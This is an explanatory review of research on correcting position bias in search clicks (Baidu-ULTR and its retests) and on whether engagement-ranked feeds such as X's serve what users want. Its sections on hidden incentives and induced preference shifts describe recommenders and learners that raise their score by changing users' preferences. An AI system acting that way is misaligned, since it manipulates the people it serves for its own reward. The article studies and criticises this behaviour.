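Zou and colleagues released Baidu-ULTR to fill this gap. It contains about 1.2 billion search sessions sampled at random from the Chinese search engine Baidu in April 2022. Each session includes the query, the titles and summaries of the results, their positions on the page, and up to 18 kinds of behaviour, such as clicks and time spent. To protect privacy, Baidu replaced the text with numbers from a private dictionary.

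For testing, experts graded 397,572 query-document pairs from 7,008 queries. A useless or outdated document gets 0, while a timely and authoritative one that meets the need behind the query gets 4. About 55% of the pairs got 0 and only 0.18% got 4.

The graded documents differ from the ones people clicked. Only 1.1% of sessions displayed more than ten results, but the experts graded the first 30 candidates from the retrieval stage and every thirtieth after that, down to rank 990. A ranker trained on the clicks therefore has to sort many poor documents of a kind that is rare in its training data.

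In the first tests by Zou and colleagues, an uncorrected model had a DCG of 6.17 over the top ten results, and four corrections scored between 6.18 and 6.24. DCG is nDCG before it is divided by the best possible score, so it can exceed 1. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found that ranking the same documents randomly scores 6.69, higher than all five models. They also found that the reweighting method had used position values built into a software library instead of values estimated from Baidu's clicks, and that over a fifth of the data was placeholders, such as results without a title. They cleaned the data and repeated the comparison.

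### The 2024 retest

Hager and colleagues trained small neural networks on 1.8 million sessions. They tested three training losses, each with and without corrections for position. A pointwise loss treats each result separately, and a listwise loss compares all the results on a page. LambdaRank compares pairs of results and gives more weight to mistakes that affect the top of the list.

They first checked that there was a bias to correct. Three estimates based on documents that had appeared at several ranks, and one based on expectation maximisation (EM), all showed that attention fell steeply from the top of the page.

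These are the results with features from a language model that they had trained themselves. The dual learning algorithm (DLA) learns relevance and propensities together, using each to reweight the other. Prediction error is the negative log-likelihood of the clicks, where lower is better, and only the pointwise models predict click probabilities:

| Training loss | Correction | Click prediction error | DCG, top ten |
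|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| | Inverse propensity scoring | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| | Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| | EM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Listwise | None | – | 7.84 |
| | Inverse propensity scoring | – | 7.89 |
| | DLA | – | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | None | – | 8.23 |
| | Pairwise debiasing | – | 8.22 |

All three pointwise corrections predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model. Across three sets of features, the two-tower model reduced the error by 4% to 8%. But the rankings hardly changed. The largest gain from a correction in the table is 0.11, which was not statistically significant, while DLA's gain of 0.05 was. Switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank, without any correction, gained 0.69. Replacing the features from Baidu's original language model with the new ones gained 1.4 to 1.7.

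When Hager and colleagues used the corrections to train the language model itself, the effects were larger but mostly harmful. The two-tower model raised the pointwise score from 7.25 to 7.46. Inverse propensity scoring lowered the pointwise score from 7.25 to 6.30 and the listwise score from 8.48 to 7.45. The best of the six language models used no correction. Each model took about 46 hours to train on four high-end processors, and the team trained only one of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

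BM25, which learns nothing from clicks, scored 9.54, higher than every click-trained model. It is an old formula that scores documents mainly by how often the query's words appear in them. Even the models that had BM25 scores among their inputs did worse than BM25 alone.

### Why the gains were so small

Hager and colleagues think the log probably did separate position from relevance, because their four estimates of attention agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They acknowledge that documents probably changed rank because of context missing from the log, rather than at random. If Baidu moved a page up when it suited the searcher's situation, all four estimates could overstate the effect of position by including clicks that were due to relevance, which would make the corrections too large. Zou and colleagues also suspect overcorrection, since clicks from a good search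 engine may not have the simple, strong bias used in simulations.

The mismatch between training and test documents probably explains much of BM25's lead. Most results in a top ten contain the query's words, so clicks among them do little to train a model to reward matching words. Matching is much more useful for separating good documents from bad ones among a thousand candidates. The queries differ too, as only 12.7% of the graded queries appear in the training clicks.

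Too little data could also explain the result, because the retest used a small fraction of the log. This is now easy to check for some methods. *CLAX* (Hager and Zoeter, 2025) describes software that trains classic click models on the full billion sessions in about two hours on a single graphics processor.

### Later tests on real clicks

An earlier shared task on part of the Baidu data gave a similar result. *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Unbiased Learning to Rank Evaluation 2 (ULTRE-2) Task*, by Niu, Mao and colleagues, provided the baselines. According to Hager and colleagues' summary of them, DLA beat uncorrected pointwise models but was only marginally better than uncorrected listwise ones.

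Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, tested corrections on clicks from about 260,000 queries on another search engine, Sogou. DLA had an nDCG over the top ten of 0.8660, against 0.8673 with no correction. They also tried three methods designed for logs from strong rankers, which Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had proposed to deal with confounding. Over the top ten, two of the three scored slightly below the uncorrected model and the best scored 0.8684, although Yu and colleagues conclude that all three consistently beat it. The clearest gain was in choosing the first result, where the method from Luo and colleagues scored 0.725 against 0.699.

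Changing the training objective raised the score on Baidu's clicks. *RewardRank* (2025) reports a DCG of 8.42 under the 2024 protocol, compared with 8.23 for uncorrected LambdaRank. This fits the earlier finding that the loss matters more than the correction. Hager's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), keeps the 2024 conclusion of "no or tiny improvements".

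### Are expert labels the right standard?

A correction could bring a ranker closer to what users want and still get lower ratings from experts. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' five grades are coarser than users' reactions to results. Their 80-page guideline can also conflict with users' judgement because it generally ranks timely documents above authoritative ones, while someone with a medical question may care more about authority.

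Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that clicks contain information that other labels miss. They trained one ranker on corrected clicks and another on grades from a language model, then scored both against expert labels. On Baidu's data, the click-trained ranker was slightly better for common queries (0.627 against 0.620) and clearly worse for rare ones (0.571 against 0.621). They suggest that many pages match the words of a common query, so the ranker has to separate them by quality and authority, which clicks reflect better than a language model's reading of the text.

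The language model's overall lead is not good evidence that it understands users better. It graded documents using the same criteria as the experts, which gives it an advantage in a test against expert grades. It also read the documents in the order the search engine had displayed them, so its grades may partly reflect that order.

Click prediction is also an unsatisfactory substitute for expert labels, because a model can use position to predict clicks better without scoring relevance more accurately. Clicks on randomly ordered results would be a better standard.

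### What averaging clicks cannot recover

Even with perfect estimates of attention, some user behaviour could not be corrected for. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis considers methods that use how the page displayed an item to convert each click or non-click into a number, then average the numbers. Inverse propensity scoring and the affine correction for trust bias both work this way.

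Suppose an item always appears in the same circumstances, where a click counts as a and a non-click counts as b. With enough displays, the average approaches:

estimate = a × P(click) + b × (1 − P(click)) = b + (a − b) × P(click)

Because the estimate is a straight-line function of the click probability, it can equal relevance for every item only if the click probability is a straight-line function of relevance. The examination hypothesis and trust bias meet this condition. So does the strict cascade model, because an item's own relevance doesn't affect whether users reach it.

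People who compare everything on the page before choosing don't meet it. Suppose the chance that they choose an item is its relevance divided by the total relevance on the page, and the other items add up to 0.5. The best a designer can do is to choose a and b so that the estimate is right at two levels of relevance. With a = 1.6 and b = −0.2, it is right at 0.1 and 1:

| True relevance | Click probability | Estimate |
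|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

The middle item would rank above one with a relevance of 0.6 whose clicks came from a page where the correction was accurate. More data would not fix this. But the estimates may still be better than raw clicks. Oosterhuis suggests that researchers aim for partial correction and stop calling the field "unbiased".

His proof doesn't cover click models such as two-tower models, which fit relevance to the data instead of averaging clicks. These models can describe more kinds of behaviour, but he finds no general guarantee that they recover relevance. Even with unlimited data, they recover it only if the model is identifiable.

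Oosterhuis also found a flaw in pairwise debiasing, one of the methods in the Baidu retest. It assumes that, at each rank, the click probability is a fixed multiple t⁺ of relevance r, and the non-click probability is a fixed multiple t⁻ of 1 − r. The two probabilities must add up to 1:

t⁺ × r + t⁻ × (1 − r) = 1

If two items with different relevance ever appear at the same rank, this holds for both only when t⁺ and t⁻ are both 1. Clicks would then already equal relevance, and there would be nothing to correct. It is therefore unsurprising that the method didn't help on Baidu's data, although its inventors reported promising results in practice.

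### A click model that reports its doubts

Ordinary click models estimate each propensity and each item's relevance as a single value, with no indication of how reliable it is. The model that Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis presented in July 2026 gives a probability distribution for each, described by a mean and a confidence. For a mean relevance of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.15 at a confidence of 10 and 0.016 at a confidence of 1,000. A designer could use this to tell well-supported estimates from guesses and to decide which items to explore.

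In simulations on two search datasets, the model predicted clicks better than an ordinary version, and its estimates of attention were centred near the true values. It was about as accurate as the ordinary version at predicting how many clicks other rankers would get. Most of its distributions covered the true number, but a few missed it.

The widths of the distributions are only a rough guide to uncertainty. In theory, the training objective is highest when the distributions narrow to the single best-fitting set of values, so any remaining width depends on details such as when training stops. The model also treats propensity and relevance as independent. Item B's 10% click rate could come from a propensity of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.5, or the reverse. Independent distributions that allow both values for each quantity must also allow 0.2 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.5, which give click rates of 4%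 and 25% and don't fit the data.

All the clicks were generated from the same product formula that the model assumes. The model's distributions therefore measure uncertainty about the values in that formula, but they don't account for the chance that the formula is wrong, a possibility that the Baidu results raise.

### Tests on live users

Live tests measure what people do, which avoids the dispute over expert labels. The tests described in earlier sections had mixed results. At Ant Group, gradient interpolation raised click rates by about 3%, while two standard corrections lowered them by about as much. Zalando's correction did not significantly change engagement or financial measures. Zhang and colleagues' method got more clicks on a web store than a model that ignored confounding, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of position correction as a whole.

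The cleanest test of reweighting is the one by Joachims and colleagues, because both rankers learned from the same clicks. If the two had been equally good, a result as lopsided as 95 wins and 60 losses would occur less than 1% of the time. But the test was run on one small site and didn't measure how much more useful the results were.

Live tests can also underrate a new model, because it usually gets a small share of traffic while the existing model shapes most of the data. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports that this often skewed results at the gaming platform Roblox in favour of the existing model. This bias could hide part of the benefit of a position correction, since the feedback loop weakens only once the corrected rankings supply much of the training data.

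Selective publication probably biases the record in the other direction, because companies have little reason to publish failed corrections. The two losses at Ant Group were published as comparisons for a new method that won.

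## Is corrected engagement what users want?

Position corrections estimate what people would click if every item had the same chance of being seen, but people can still regret what they clicked. Suppose someone reads two posts with equal care, replies angrily to one, and later wishes the feed had shown her neither. Her reply counts as genuine engagement because placement had nothing to do with it. But it is poor evidence of user value, meaning what she would endorse on reflection. Correcting for clickbait or video length helps only when the title or length caused the problem.

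### Taking more than one wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may refill the bowl while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely guess that the guest wanted more.

Their model splits a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered self, which looks ahead. They treat the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. A session works like this:

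- Each item is worth v on average to the considered self until she has had enough. After each item, she still wants more with probability q.
- Each item costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead.
- With probability p, an item also appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides, and she leaves if she has had enough.

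On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) items and then consumes another p/(1 − p) on impulse, so:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = v/(1 − q) − W × session length

Here is an invented example with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
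| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by 50%, so a live test that measured session length would show the same result for each, although one made the user worse off and the other made her better off. If the platform raised p to 0.9, a session would average 14 items and have a net value of −4. The considered self can foresee this, so she would stop opening the app. Engagement would rise steadily and then drop to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

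The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but it wrongly assumes that their choices reveal what they want. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

### What X's feed adds up

X's For You feed scores each post by predicting fifteen user actions, then weighting and adding the predictions. None of these actions is a judgement of whether the post was worth seeing, though "not interested" comes close. X has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, and the model learns relevance from each user's history. Later steps lower the scores of posts by repeated authors and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

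The published description lists which kinds of action count for or against a post, but not how much each one counts. These weights can determine which post ranks higher. In code released in 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while another has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the first scores 0.10 + 0.054, or about 0.15, and the second scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The second post ranks higher even if most of its replies are complaints.

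The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the high weight that the 2023 formula gave to negative feedback. It also welcomed that the formula did not appear to predict whether people would pause over a post while scrolling, which they may do for posts they would never share, but the 2026 list includes such pauses.

### Asking people about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter that tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated all of these tweets in random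 order, so a tweet's place in the feed could not account for the ratings.

These are the differences between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
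| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent there, so for politics, time spent conflicted with what users said they wanted. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Some of the difference could come from tweets by accounts the participants did not follow.

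In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem by examining which posts from followed accounts the algorithm promoted. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and asked them how much each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, mattered to them. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts.

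For each user, the researchers compared the order of her own values with the order of the values in her feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from the accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with their values, but the values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15. What people did with posts varied by the type of action:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
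|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts that offend their values, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They caution that nobody has tested this causally. The evidence on replies is also thin. The data contain 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8% of such actions were replies, which would be about 65. In a replication, the correlation for amplified values was still negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

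The amplification figures also seem to be estimated across users, not separately for each one. If so, the negative correlation means that the algorithm promotes values most people rank low, but it doesn't show that the algorithm picks posts each user would object to.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates its results when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, matched people's values fairly well. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送"煽动愤怒情绪"的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), X's former head of product said that the company had since adjusted the algorithm and cut recommendations of rage-inducing content by an order of magnitude. Both audits predate the code that X released in 2026, so neither measures the current feed.

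### The case for engagement

One reason to keep using engagement data is that some likes and reposts match people's values. Another is that people return more often to feeds ranked by it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several of the platforms had given some users a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time there and were less likely to keep coming back. In 2020 experiments, such a feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

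Less time on a platform could be good for people, as the example with the tempting feed shows. But a chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feeds in that comparison also used quality ratings, so engagement ranking alone doesn't explain the difference.

Platforms can instead ask users what they want, but surveys have problems too. Platforms can ask about only a tiny fraction of posts, so they train models to predict the remaining answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on wording, and asking whether a post makes you angry gives different results from asking whether it would make people angry. On a five-point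 scale, most people choose 4 or 5.

Platforms can also choose survey questions that serve their own purposes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

Surveys have an advantage over clicks because a platform can choose at random whom to ask and about which posts. On most platforms, a small group of very active users accounts for much of the engagement. Feedback from buttons such as "show me less of this" is similarly unbalanced, since at most a few percent of users press them. Some people also block or report posts strategically to reduce the posts' reach.

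Ranking by what users say they want can also have side effects. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility and no more content from the reader's own side than the other two feeds. A real platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, so it might find civil posts from the other side that people want to read.

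### The incentive to change users

A recommender can also raise its score by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, even though doing so would raise its score. They warn that changing the training method can cause the learner to start acting on a hidden incentive, even if the score is calculated in the same way.

One of their tests is a repeated game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The designers want a learner that considers only the present round, so it should always defect. Cooperating would mean that it was giving up points now to improve its own future situation, as a recommender might by cultivating a taste that is easy to satisfy.

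With ordinary training, the learners defected. Adding population-based training, which copies the most successful learners, often led them to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. The Q-learner mostly repeated its previous move, so its cooperative moves tended to coincide with the higher rewards from earlier cooperation.

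Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It rotates several learners through copies of the environment, so a learner that changes one copy moves to another before it can benefit. This worked in their simple tests but not in their simulated news recommender. In the news simulation, population-based training caused more drift in users than ordinary training only once the recommender's accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive to change users.

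#### Penalising changes in preference

Some recommenders are trained to maximise engagement over a long period, which gives them a direct incentive to change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting these changes before release. Their method trains a model on past choices to estimate how each user's preferences would develop under a new recommender. It then values the items that the user would choose in three ways:

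- by the preferences she would have at that point
- by the preferences she started with
- by the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations

The last is a rough approximation of how people would change without a recommender. An ordinary system maximises only the first value, so it can score well by changing someone's preferences. The penalised version maximises the sum of all three.

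In their simulation, where they knew the users' true preferences, the recommenders scored as follows:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its items had no value by users' original standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might find hard to accept.

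A real platform would have to rely on estimated preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used estimates to train and evaluate the recommenders, the penalised one still scored higher. But the unpenalised one's estimated total was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36, so a company using this method could underestimate the harm.

The simulation makes some preferences easier to predict than others, which builds in a reward for manipulation. The penalty also doesn't distinguish manipulated changes in taste from welcome ones. For example, someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has also moved away from her initial preferences.

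#### Evidence from real feeds

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. A 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues has since shown that a deployed feed can change political attitudes. Among its nearly 5,000 participants, turning the algorithm off had no effect comparable to turning it on, according to Science Media Centre España's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that the effects persisted after people returned to a chronological feed.

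This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that training favoured the model because it changed people's attitudes. X's formula predicts immediate actions, so it doesn't directly reward changing users. But companies routinely test several versions on live users and keep those that raise engagement over weeks or months. This resembles population-based training and could favour a version that changes users, even if no single model is optimised to do so. It is not yet known whether this happens on real platforms.

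### Surveys, quality ratings and longer horizons

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences and enjoyed them more. With the ones based on ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A designer therefore still has to decide how much enjoyment in the moment should count.

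Platforms have tested milder changes that keep engagement in the formula and add other signals. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

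There is more public evidence on quality ratings, which score an item regardless of who sees it. Facebook removed some of these ratings from the feeds of a random group of users. Removing the ratings for clickbait and ad-filled websites had the largest effect. After a month, the group was more active and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and increased after three months. Platforms typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would have favoured the worse feed in both cases.

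Users can also set the criteria themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people choose how much weight their feed gives to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Ziv Epstein, who led the 2026 study of X, warns that such feeds might mostly echo people's tastes.

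#### Pinterest's search for signs of return

Pinterest, where people collect images called pins, looks for behaviour in one visit that predicts whether people will keep coming back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team trained a model to predict who would make this change and used it to choose which actions to reward.

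Clicking on pins and browsing many topics seemed to predict a return when the team compared each person's activity with her own past levels. After the team adjusted for exposure by counting actions per pin seen, both predicted a lower chance of return. Saving pins and exploring related ones still predicted a return.

The ranker now learns to predict a reward for what happens after each recommendation:

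reward = Σ γ^(i−1) × value of the i-th later action

γ is a discount of at most 1, so later actions count for less. With γ = 0.9 and saves worth 1 each, a user who saves the first and third pins she sees afterwards adds 1 + 0.81, or 1.81. The system also penalises pins that people open and abandon within a second. In live tests, these rewards improved engagement and retention, and Pinterest uses them in its home feed, search and notifications.

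The reasoning behind the rewards rests on observational data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They found that deeper actions are associated with longer sessions, and longer sessions with faster returns, but people who already love Pinterest probably do all three. The live tests are stronger evidence that the rewards bring people back.

Retention is also a proxy for user value. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's considered self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But the user returns whenever the net value is above zero, so she would return to both the tempting feed worth 1 and the worthwhile feed worth 7. Real people may also return out of habit, with little deliberation. And a recommender rewarded for return visits can succeed by changing people into users who come back more often, which is the incentive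 Carroll and colleagues tried to penalise.
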